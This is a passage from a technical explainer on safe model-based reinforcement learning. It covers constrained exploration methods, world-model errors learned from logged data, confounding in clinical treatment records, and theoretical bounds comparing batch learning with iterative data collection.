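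Pessimism seems to help the final policy. When As and colleagues averaged the five models' predictions instead, the policies were generally less safe and earned less reward, and the agent failed to learn one task, which involved pressing buttons. LAMBDA itself earned a reward of only 0.3 on a task in which the robot had to push a box to a goal. The box blocked the camera's view of the goal, and the agent succeeded when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

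Learning from fewer steps is itself a safety advantage. On the Car task, LAMBDA incurred about 1.5 times as much safety cost per training step as PPO-Lag, which has no world model. But LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps and PPO-Lag for 10 million, so LAMBDA's total safety cost during training was about 85% lower.

### A cost predictor with a constrained planner

SafeDreamer uses a single world model and does not look for the worst case, so it depends on an accurate cost predictor. When it trains a policy on imagined rollouts, it uses the same rule for λ as LAMBDA.

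The limit of 2 is strict for a single plan because the planner scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode. If the episode lasts 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost below 0.03.

Because this test ignores hazards beyond step 15, Huang and colleagues built a version that also penalises long-term cost. Among the plans that pass, it prefers those with the highest

predicted reward − λ × predicted long-term cost

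where the long-term cost includes the cost critic's estimate of what happens after step 15. Here λ depends on the costs of real episodes, so the penalty responds when the robot has more accidents than the model predicted. In a task with many obstacles, this version behaved more cautiously than the planner without the penalty.

SafeDreamer's final policies did well in several driving simulations. In a racing game in which every step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, SafeDreamer earned a reward of 763 with a cost of 0.04. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, earned 775 with a cost of 580, so almost all of the skidding was unnecessary. In a simulated Formula One task, SafeDreamer reduced the cost from 56.4 to 0.4, but the reward fell more sharply, from 32.2 to 25.3. In a traffic simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests at an average cost of 2.2, although it had trained on the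 same road with the other vehicles in different positions.

Huang and colleagues report that their agents behaved safely from the beginning of training. However, the first data come from a random policy, and the method does not limit what that policy does.

### Exploring only where the worst case is acceptable

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses safety during learning. Its method, also called ActSafe, starts with a set of policies known to respect the limit and gradually adds others.

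ActSafe needs a model that estimates its own error. For every state and action, the model gives a prediction μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ. The model is *well calibrated* if, with high probability, the true next state is within βσ of μ for every state and action throughout training. For example, if a well-calibrated model predicts that the Car will stop 40 cm from a hazard, with σ = 5 cm and β = 2, the Car should stop between 30 and 50 cm away. In its theoretical analysis, ActSafe uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for σ.

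In each episode, ActSafe works like this:

1. It considers every model that is consistent with the ranges so far and calculates each policy's highest expected cost under any of them, P(π).
2. It adds a new policy π to the safe set if the set already contains a similar policy π′ for which P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d. D is an upper bound on how much more the new policy could cost, based on how much its actions differ.
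3. It chooses the policy in the safe set that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states, and runs it in the environment.
4. It refits the model with the new data and repeats the process.

Suppose the limit is 25, a known safe policy has a worst-case cost of 15, and a new policy's cost could be up to 12 higher. The sum is 27, so ActSafe can't add the new policy to the safe set yet. After a few more episodes, the model is less uncertain, and the known policy's worst-case cost falls to 12. The sum is now 24, so ActSafe adds the new policy. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring and chooses the policy in the set with the highest reward.

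ActSafe is thus designed to find the false alarms that the ordinary cycle leaves uncorrected. The agent seeks out states where the model's predictions are uncertain, but uses only policies whose worst case is acceptable. LAMBDA's optimism has a slightly different effect, because it leads the agent only to states where it might earn a high reward. As and colleagues argue that an agent must also explore to prove more policies safe, since the best policy may lie outside the set initially known to be safe.

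They prove that ActSafe respects the limit throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The initial set contains at least one policy that really does respect the limit.
- Small changes in state or action cause only proportionally small changes in the next state and the cost, and the maximum rate of change is known.
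- The true dynamics are smooth enough for the Gaussian process to represent, with a known bound on their complexity.
- Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed.
- The reward and cost functions are known, and only the dynamics have to be learned.

Some of these are doubtful even for the Car. In the older version of its benchmark, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so a small movement can change the cost disproportionately. Collisions change a robot's speed just as abruptly. The guarantee also covers only the average cost per episode, not the cost of each episode.

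The rule for adding policies is also very cautious over long episodes. D covers the case where a different action at any step makes the whole episode as costly as possible. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and 10 units to spare, the new action could shift the next state by at most about 0.00001 of the standard deviation of the random disturbances on average, so the safe set would barely grow.

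For harder tasks, As and colleagues use a practical version that builds on recent world models such as Dreamer. They report that it explored well using camera images, with significantly fewer violations than other methods. The proof extends to other models only if they are well calibrated, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

### A limit that adapts to the policy

Latyshev and colleagues designed a more recent method, SPOWL, to avoid the problem with fixed limits, which block exploration early in training if low and allow too much harm later if high.

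SPOWL trains a policy with a λ penalty, as LAMBDA does, and uses that policy to set reward and cost thresholds for the planner. At every time step, it simulates the policy over the next three steps and calculates the average predicted reward and cost, including the critics' estimates of later reward and cost. It then searches for plans with at least that much reward and no more than that cost. If it finds none, it uses the policy's own plans.

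As a further check before acting, the method uses the planned action only if the critics predict that it will earn at least as much reward as the policy's action and incur no more cost. In the experiments, more than 60% of the actions came from the planner.

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2, training each agent for 5 million steps. SPOWL's world model comes from TD-MPC2, which ignores cost.

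| Task | Method | Reward | Final cost | Training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive to a goal | SPOWL | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| | SafeDreamer | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | SPOWL | 10.0 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 121.9 |
| Four-legged robot, walk to a goal | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 |
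| | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 |

On the Car's task, SPOWL earned 90% of TD-MPC2's reward with 2% of its final cost. SPOWL's cost was higher during training, at about 11 times its final level per episode, and totaled about 56,500 over 5 million steps.

SPOWL's main advantage over SafeDreamer is higher reward. Its final cost and training cost were each lower in only two of the seven tasks in the full comparison. But SafeDreamer's costs were low partly because some of its agents hardly learned to do anything. In one task it could not start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the robot's episodes could end sooner. The team that developed SPOWL ran the comparison with sensor readings instead of images, so the results may understate what SafeDreamer can do.

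The experiments also suggest that more pessimism can make a policy worse. SPOWL has five cost critics. Training them towards their highest estimate exaggerated costs and produced worse policies, while training them towards the lowest led to dangerous violations. The average worked best. Exaggeration probably builds up because each critic learns partly from earlier estimates.

Under its adaptive limit, SPOWL accepts plans that are no more dangerous than the current policy, which is a weak standard while that policy is still unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training and say they are working on reducing them.

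### Whether safe exploration assumes its own conclusion

ActSafe can only start from a policy that is already safe. A sceptic could object that this assumes a solution to the problem the method is meant to solve. The same objection applies to the smoothness bounds, which are prior knowledge about the environment. If someone sets them too low, the guarantee no longer holds, possibly without any warning.

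As and colleagues reply that guaranteeing safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic. This seems right, because an agent that knows nothing has no way to tell whether even its first action is safe. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and SPOWL can start without a safe policy only because they allow violations during training.

The assumption is also weaker than it may appear, because the initial policy doesn't have to be good at the task. As Huang and colleagues note, the robots in these benchmarks start each episode clear of obstacles, so standing still is safe. Stopping might also be a safe initial policy for a slow warehouse robot. ActSafe adds a way to get from a safe but useless policy to a useful one.

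The objection is stronger where doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a motorway cannot simply stop, and withholding treatment may harm a patient. Even with a safe start, ActSafe can reach a better policy only through a series of small changes that are each provably safe, so it may never find a good policy that requires very different behaviour. As and colleagues suggest obtaining the initial policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The guarantee then also depends on how accurate the simulator is or what the demonstrations left out.

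## What another agent's logs leave out

Recorded demonstrations can supply a safe starting policy, but a person driving home doesn't try different actions to learn what the car can do. A world model trained on the driver's logs can therefore be wrong about situations that never came up, actions the driver never tried, and actions the driver took for reasons the sensors didn't record.

### States the other agent never reached

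Suppose a careful driver skids for a total of two seconds in 100 hours, and a camera records ten frames per second. The logs contain 3.6 million frames, of which 20 show a skid. A model that never predicts a skid is wrong on only one frame in 180,000, so its average error is very low. An agent that learns from these logs will probably skid more often than the driver did, because its policy is an imperfect copy of the driver's, and the model will have learned about skids from only those 20 frames.

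In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) measured how closely a model's errors follow gaps like this one. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games, and trained a world model on 200 of the tasks. They call a prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but no longer matches the simulator. In a game of Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. The error can also already be in the internal state, as when the encoder receives an image of an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze from the training data.

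Maps of training data density and model error for four of the tasks showed that large errors were concentrated where the data were sparse, especially at the edges of the area the data had reached.

They also compared several ways of detecting failures, meaning rollouts no more accurate than repeating the last real frame. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number of training frames for the task scored 0.53 and the distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.73, so how close the training data was to the case at hand predicted failure much better than how much data there was.

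Three of the model's own warning signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94. One turns a predicted state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. Another measures how much a prediction changes during its last refinement steps, and the third measures how much it varies with its random starting noise. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error across 9,000 test sequences. These results link the warning signals to errors, but they don't directly link coverage to errors. The amount of motion in the scene also scored 0.93, so the signals may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting fast scenes.

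Hansen and Wang also tested which kind of data fills a gap best. They took the ten tasks the model had never seen, collected 50 episodes of each in several ways, and continued training on each set separately. The middle columns below show, in decibels, how much better the model predicted than repeating the last frame would. The planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of new data | Predicting expert episodes | Predicting human play | Planning score |
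|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| Agent that does nothing | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | +2.6 | +3.0 | 0.362 |
| Person playing freely | +2.2 | +5.6 | 0.362 |
| Agent seeking out high warning signals | +2.7 | +3.4 | 0.325 |

The model trained on expert data looks better than the one trained on human play when both are tested on the expert's own episodes, but it is much worse when they are tested on human play. A developer who sets aside part of a driver's logs as a test set runs only the first test, which does not measure how the model performs once the agent leaves the driver's usual routes.

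In the table, though, the value of an agent's own experience depends on how the agent collects it. Random actions, which are how most online agents begin, produced a worse planner than expert data or even no new data. The agent that deliberately went where its warning signals were high did much better, reaching 90% of the expert's score without any expert data. These planning scores come from only three episodes per task and measure reward, not safety cost.

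Researchers can make logs more varied by disturbing the agent while it collects them. For their main dataset, Hansen and Wang weakened, reversed or repeated an expert policy's actions for a few steps, then let the expert take over again. The resulting data include both the disturbances and the expert's recoveries. A human driver could do something similar on a test track but could hardly do it in traffic. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

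### Actions the other agent never tried

Good coverage of states is not enough if the other agent always took the same action in each one. If an earlier controller always braked in time near hazards, a model can fit its logs perfectly by learning that being near a hazard is safe, much as in policy confounding. That model also predicts a safe outcome when the Car accelerates near a hazard.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that this holds in general. Let each record contain a situation x, an action a and an outcome y, and suppose the collecting policy π always takes the same action in the same situation, so that a = π(x). Take any model f(x, a) and construct a second model that ignores the action it receives:

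h(x) = f(x, π(x))

In every record, the action is π(x), so h and f make the same prediction and the same error. More logs from the same collecting policy cannot change this, because the action in every new record is also π(x).

The proof shows that a model that ignores actions can fit the logs equally well, but not that training will produce one. A network may apply what it learned from similar situations where the action was different. Real drivers also vary their actions, although small differences in how hard someone brakes reveal almost nothing about the effects of accelerating.

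If the logs include two different actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed, training favours a model that uses actions over one that ignores them. A model that ignores actions has to give both the same chance of success. Its total logarithmic error on the pair is lowest at 50%, where it is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that gives the successful action a 95% chance of success and the failed one 5% has a total error of only 0.10.

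Hansen and Wang tested for the same fault by shuffling the actions among recorded cases, which should sharply raise a model's prediction error if the model uses the actions. On the ten new tasks, shuffling raised their original model's error by only 12%. It doubled the error after training on 50 expert episodes per task, and raised it by 142% after training on human play.

### Repairing a model with constructed failures

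Xu and colleagues developed a method called CureWM, which creates the missing pairs on purpose:

1. It takes a successful demonstration, such as a robot arm moving a cup, and divides it into phases (approach, grasp, carry and place).
2. From a chosen moment, it alters the actions. The robot might grip too weakly, let go too early or tilt its wrist, each at several levels of severity. The earlier actions stay the same.
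3. The robot or a simulator carries out the altered sequence, and the result determines whether it counts as a success or a failure.
4. The world model continues training on the new failures and successes together with its original data. Its architecture and training objective do not change.

The third step matters because many altered sequences still work. In the main experiment, 580 of the 822 new training records were successes. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 as failures, the model became much worse at distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

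The CureWM experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The world model is part of Cosmos Policy, a system that predicts a value for an action sequence, with higher values for likely success. Its original training data included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, so the problem was not a complete absence of failures. The results below are for one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, with 484 failing sequences and 1,196 successful ones. Both models received the same amount of extra training.

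| | Original data only | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a value above 0.5 ("optimism") | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successes with a value of 0.5 or below (false alarms) | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Average value of successes minus that of failures | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| Chance of ranking a success above a failure | 0.495 | 0.743 |

Before the repair, the model's values were useless for choosing between these sequences. Afterwards they were informative, but there were more false alarms. That is usually a good trade-off for safety, as long as the agent still has an acceptable action left. However, the 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs. The other three ranged from 37.6% to 43.0%, and the average of all four was 37.9%.

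The test was also fairly easy, because its failures came from the same kinds of alteration, at the same levels of severity, as the failures used for training. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the model's original data. When Xu and colleagues removed one kind of alteration from training and then tested on it, the results were uneven. In one set of tests, optimism about letting go too early still fell from 52% to 23%, but optimism about tilting the wrist rose from 58% to 70%. The model seems to have learned more about particular mistakes than about mistakes in general.

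A low rate of optimism about failures can also be misleading. On another group of LIBERO tasks, for which CureWM had no constructed failures, the repaired model was optimistic about only 2.5% of failures. But it also gave low values to 99.4% of the successes, so it was predicting failure for almost everything.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and places it elsewhere. This time the world model, Ctrl-World, predicted video. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. After the model was trained on successful demonstrations from this scene, its predictions were optimistic for 65 of 71 verified failures.

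They then trained one copy further on 31 successful runs, and a second copy (CureWM) on the same runs plus 90 constructed failures and 24 altered runs that had succeeded. Of 30 failing sequences from new demonstrations, the first copy was optimistic on 27 and the second on 10. Adding only the 24 altered successes did not help, which suggests that the failures made the difference, although the second copy also had more data overall.

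Three volunteers also judged the predicted videos for 15 of the failing sequences, without seeing what had really happened. The majority saw a success in 8 of the 15 videos from the model before repair and in none of the 15 from CureWM. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated false successes compared with the volunteers' judgments, but both showed fewer after the repair. The repair did not carry over to a second task, picking up a cube with the arm, where the model improved only when it trained on failures with the cube.

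Dropping a cup 90 times does little harm, but the same method for a car would require 90 crashes or a simulator good enough to replace them. Such a simulator would make a learned model less necessary.

### Constructed failures and the policy's own failures

An alternative is to let the policy fail by itself. These failures would be the agent's own experience and would show the mistakes the policy really makes. Xu and colleagues ran the Cosmos policy for 8,000 simulated episodes and obtained 238 failures. They trained one copy of the model on 140 of these and another on 140 constructed failures. Both copies had the same number of failures per task, the same other training data and the same training time.

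| Training data | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With 140 fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With 140 constructed failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the predicted values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, while the constructed failures lowered mainly the values of failing actions, possibly because each one begins exactly like a success and then diverges. About half of the policy's failures had a matching success from the same starting position, but the actions differed from the first step, so the data did not isolate which difference mattered.

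But all the test failures were constructed, which favours the model trained on constructed failures. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and Xu and colleagues do not conclude that policy failures are ineffective in general. A fairer comparison would also test both models on new policy failures, since a safety filter would have to catch those.

Better prediction did not lead to better control either. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot completed 94.8% of its tasks after training with CureWM and 96.4% after the same amount of training on the original data. In a simulated kitchen, the original version opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts, while a version trained on constructed grasping failures opened it in 17. Longer training raised this to 26.

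This is partly because Cosmos Policy predicts actions as well as outcomes, so training on a failed run also teaches it to imitate that run. When Xu and colleagues switched off this imitation for failed runs, the robot closed a pair of doors in all 30 trials, up from 23, but it still opened the drawer only 20 times. Using the repaired values to choose among several candidate plans brought no clear benefit.

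### Predicting failures from successes

A model may not need failures from the task itself if it can transfer what it learned in one situation to another. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about Prophet, a world model that predicts video of a robot from its planned actions. They fine-tuned Prophet using only successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings, and report that it still produced realistic failures, such as a gripper that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it.

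Their evidence is a set of example videos, and they did not measure how often the predicted failures matched real ones. Prophet had also been pretrained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots and tasks, so its training data covered a far wider range of actions than the BRIDGE demonstrations contain. The claim is therefore compatible with Xu and colleagues' proof, which allows for this kind of transfer.

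There is some indirect evidence that Prophet's predictions depend on a policy's actions. Three robot policies trained inside Prophet succeeded 6 to 18 percentage points more often in a separate simulator. With a version of Prophet fine-tuned on a real arm's recordings, the gain on that arm was 25 to 30 points. Policies could hardly improve this much if the predictions didn't depend on their actions. But a model can be accurate enough to help a policy learn which grasp works better and still be badly wrong about how often, or why, a grasp fails.

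*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, though not on Prophet. It ran five robot policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, both in the original simulator and in each of seven learned world models, and compared how the policies failed.

The world models misjudged how often a policy failed by choosing the wrong goal or by carrying out the right one badly. Their average error was between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points between two runs of the original simulator. They were also poor at predicting where in a task each policy tended to fail. Across policies, their correlation with the original simulator was between −0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.90 for a repeat run. In a task of sorting blocks by size, 66% of one policy's episodes failed at grasping the small block. One world model predicted only 6%, with most failures happening later,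 when the robot put the block down.

The most important result for safety is that the world models underestimated the effect of small scene changes in 95.2% of comparisons. The benchmark contains 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate differs by at least 30 percentage points between them. For instance, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

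The 95.2% partly reflects how the pairs were selected, because a large difference leaves more room to understate it than to overstate it. Still, the best model for each kind of change predicted even the direction of the change correctly in only 59% to 76% of cases. The benchmark does not show why the models fail. Possible causes include gaps in their training data and the design of the models.

### Reasons the logs do not record

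In the cases so far, the logs contain too few examples of something, but confounding can make a model predict the effects of actions wrongly even when the logs contain plenty of examples of every action.

Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients with the same disease. Half of the cases are severe, and doctors can see this at the bedside, but nobody records it. The doctors give a drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones.

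| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 900, of whom 360 die | 100, of whom 60 die |
| Mild patients | 100, of whom 5 die | 900, of whom 90 die |
| What the logs show | 1,000, of whom 365 die (36.5%) | 1,000, of whom 150 die (15%) |

A world model trained on these logs predicts that the drug more than doubles the risk of death. A planner using that model would withhold the drug from everyone, with a predicted death rate of 15%. The actual rate would be 35%, because the untreated group would now include all the severe patients. Giving the drug to everyone would reduce it to 22.5%. The doctors' own choices led to a rate of 25.75%, so the learned policy would be worse than theirs.

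The error lies in which patients the model averages over. If y is the outcome and u is the unrecorded severity, the logs give

p(y | a) = Σᵤ p(u | a) · p(y | a, u)

To predict the effect of imposing action a on every patient, the model should use p(u), the overall share of severe patients, which is 50%. Instead it uses p(u | a), the share among patients who received that action, which is 90% for the drug and 10% for no drug.

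More logs of the same kind would only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong answer. An ensemble would not help either, because every member would learn the same 36.5% and 15%. Methods that penalise poorly covered actions would penalise neither action, since half the patients received the drug and half did not.

Without further assumptions, the logs only narrow each policy's death rate to a wide range. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds for problems like this. Of all 2,000 patients, 365, or 18.25%, received the drug and died. The logs don't show what the drug would have done for the untreated half, so treating everyone could lead to anywhere from 18.25% to 68.25% deaths. Treating no one could lead to anywhere from 7.5% to 57.5%. These ranges contain the true rates but overlap too much to show which policy is better.

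### Why recorded inputs remove the bias

The bias disappears if whoever chooses the actions uses only information in the record. Let x be everything the record contains about a patient before treatment. If the agent chooses using only x, and perhaps a random number, then among patients with the same x, the severity u has the same distribution whichever action the agent chose: p(u | x, a) = p(u | x). For these patients, the logged average for an action therefore equals the average if that action were imposed.

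In the example, an agent with no information about severity might give the drug to a random half of the patients. Each group of 1,000 would contain about 500 severe cases, and about 225 patients would die with the drug and 350 without it. The agent would learn the correct death rates from its own experience, 22.5% with the drug and 35% without it, but 575 patients in total would have died, 60 more than under the doctors.

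Logs from any agent are free of this bias if they include everything the agent used to choose its actions. An earlier robot controller's logs can meet this condition, but a human driver's rarely do, because the driver may have slowed down after hearing a siren or catching a pedestrian's eye. The world model must also use the whole record. If the controller reacted to a distance sensor and the developer trains the model only on camera images, the bias returns because the training data omits a reason for the controller's actions.

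Even with the bias removed, the agent cannot tell which patients are severe. The 22.5% figure is correct as an average, but it combines a 40% risk for severe patients with a 5% risk for the others. An agent that must keep every patient's risk below 30%, for example, would still need to find out who is severe.

### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes what happens when a sequence model learns from an expert who had information the model lacks, and then acts for itself. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item from everything that came before, including earlier actions. In the expert's logs, an action is evidence of what the expert knew. The model's own actions are not, but the model still treats them as if they were, an error the paper calls a delusion.

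In the drug example, 90% of the logged patients who received the drug were severe cases. Suppose a model trained on these logs controls the treatment and picks the drug at random. The patient still has a 50% chance of being a severe case, but the model will then make predictions as if the chance were 90%. If the next decision is about a risky operation that only severe cases need, the model may favour operating just because it gave the drug, and this error can affect its decisions for the rest of the episode.

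Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. The agent should update its beliefs about the patient from what it observes after giving the drug, but not from the fact that it gave the drug. A standard sequence model trained on logs does not make this distinction by itself. Ortega and colleagues show that the model can learn it if the expert provides corrections for situations the learner has produced, instead of only a record of what the expert did. This requires some interaction, so a fixed set of logs is not enough.

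### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to real hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses.

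To build the AI Clinician's simple world model, Komorowski and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, then counted how often each combination led from one state to another over the next four hours. They used the model to calculate the policy with the best predicted survival. In records from a separate group of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended.

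That comparison can fail in the same way as the model. In the drug example, the learned policy is to treat no one. Mortality was 15% among patients whose doctors agreed with the policy and 36.5% among the rest, so the policy would look very good, even though following it would raise mortality to 35%. The real records contain dozens of measurements per patient, which should reduce the problem a great deal. But they leave out some of what a doctor notices at the bedside, and nobody can tell from the records how much bias remains.

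*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that readers should ask of such studies, including whether the algorithm had access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions and how much of the data is relevant to the new policy. A three-day record contains 18 decisions, one every four hours. If a doctor had an independent 50% chance of choosing the policy's dose each time, only about one record in 262,000 would match the policy throughout. The two databases in the AI Clinician study together contained fewer than 100,000 admissions. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but an estimate for a policy that differs much from the doctors' choices may still depend on very few patients.

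Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a more practical critique of the study. They looked at the doses the AI Clinician would recommend for individual patients and questioned whether these made clinical sense. A policy can look good on average over thousands of patients even if it would recommend alarming treatments for a few of them.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) addressed this concern more directly in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision and checked how often the AI Clinician recommended them. It recommended three of the four less often than human doctors did, with no significant difference for the fourth. They then retrained the policy with a reward that discouraged such decisions, which made it safer by this measure. Explicit rules like these can block dangers that doctors already recognise,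 but they do not correct a treatment effect that the model has learned wrongly from the records.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of when to add one drug, vasopressin. The learned rule starts it earlier and in more patients than doctors usually do. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment followed the rule were less likely to die in hospital. But as in the earlier drug example, this adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. A randomised trial could, because chance would decide whose treatment follows the rule.

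## The two sources compared in theory and in controlled experiments

In the batch method, as Ross and Bagnell call it, a developer fits a world model to a fixed set of logs, computes the policy with the lowest predicted cost, and puts that policy into use. Cost here means whatever the agent should minimise, so it can combine poor task performance with harm. Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse the batch method's policy can be than any alternative, and a better limit for an agent that keeps adding its own experience to the data.

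### A guarantee for learning from logs alone

The earlier bound on a fixed policy's cost uses the model's average error in the states that the policy visits. A developer who has only logs can at best estimate the average error in the states the logs contain. The *coverage factor*, c(π), connects these two averages. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of the share of the policy's time spent there to the share of the logs recorded there. As before, earlier steps count for more in the policy's share. The model's average error in the states the policy visits is at most c(π) times its average error in the logs.

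Suppose a narrow gap between two hazards makes up 0.1% of the Car's logs, but the new policy spends 20% of its time there. The coverage factor is then at least 200. If the model's L1 error is 1 in the gap and 0 everywhere else, its average error is 0.001 in the logs but 0.2 along the new policy's path. With a maximum cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the total cost can be at most 10. The earlier bound on the error in the predicted total is 0.045 for a policy that drives like the one in the logs, and 9 for the new policy.

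Applying that bound twice gives the guarantee for the batch method. Let π̂ be the learned policy, π′ any alternative, J the real total cost of a policy, and ε the model's average L1 error in the logs. Let H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the maximum cost per step.

1. The real cost of π̂ is at most its predicted cost plus ½ · c(π̂) · H · ε.
2. The predicted cost of π̂ is at most the predicted cost of π′ plus a planning error, e, which is zero if the planner found the best policy according to the model.
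3. The predicted cost of π′ is at most its real cost plus ½ · c(π′) · H · ε.

Adding these up gives

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + e + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

Ross and Bagnell regard the factor for the alternative policy, c(π′), as unavoidable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. If the logs contain no examples of something the best policy would do, that policy's factor is infinite. Improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory.

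The main weakness of the batch method is the factor for the learned policy, c(π̂). This factor is unknown in advance because the policy depends on the model, and model exploitation tends to make it large. If the logs come from an existing controller, the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than that controller. Ross and Bagnell also constructed cases in which the learned policy is exactly as bad as the bound allows.

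The safest data for the batch method are often spread evenly over all states and actions, but this helps only in small problems. The AI Clinician's model has 750 states and 25 dose combinations, or 18,750 pairs. Evenly spread data would keep the coverage factor below 18,750 for every policy, but that is a weak guarantee, and no hospital could collect such data.

### Adding the current policy's own data

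The alternative that Ross and Bagnell propose is a version of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method they had helped to develop for imitating experts. It works in rounds:

1. The planner computes a policy from the current model.
2. Half of the new data come from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations. The other half come from running the current policy in the real environment.
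3. The learner refits the model to all the data so far, and the next round begins.

After the last round, the developer picks the best policy in the series. The guarantee becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + e + c(π′) · H · ε

where e and ε are now averages over all the rounds, and ε is the model's error on the half-and-half mixture. The factor c(π̂) has disappeared, because the current policy supplies half of the data. In the example, the gap between the hazards would make up about 10% of each new batch instead of 0.1% of the logs. An L1 error of 1 in the gap would then raise the average error on new data to about 0.1, where the developer can detect it and training can reduce it.

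The guarantee still holds only if the exploration source covers a good policy, the planner works well, and some model of the chosen type fits the combined data. The learning procedure must also be *no-regret*, meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If no model fits, the policy may be bad, but the high training error reveals the problem, which may not happen with the batch method.

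The more serious condition for safety is that someone has to run every policy in the series, including the early ones. The guarantee also covers the series' average performance, which can be good even if a few policies are disastrous.

### A simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell compared the two methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover while random forces pushed it around. In the other, it had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They tried three exploration sources: small random variations on the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls.

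All the learned models were linear. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one time step late, which these models could not represent correctly. This version tested the methods in the realistic case where every available model is somewhat wrong.

Averaged over 20 repetitions, the iterative method's results were better than the batch method's in both tasks and with every exploration source. In each version of the task, the batch method learned to hover well with only one of the three sources, while the iterative method did so with all three, given enough rounds. The iterative method also ended up hovering better than the expert, whose equations were less accurate in states far from the hover position, which the random forces often caused.

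They also tested an older method that used the expert's data only in the first round and then relied on the agent's own flights. Its performance improved at first but then levelled off, because it no longer received examples of good flying. The agent's own experience therefore worked best when combined with data from a better pilot.

### Two learners with the same data

The batch and iterative methods learned from different data, so the helicopter results cannot show whether it matters who collects the data when the data are the same. Ostrovski and colleagues designed an experiment in 2021 to test this. They took the idea from a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

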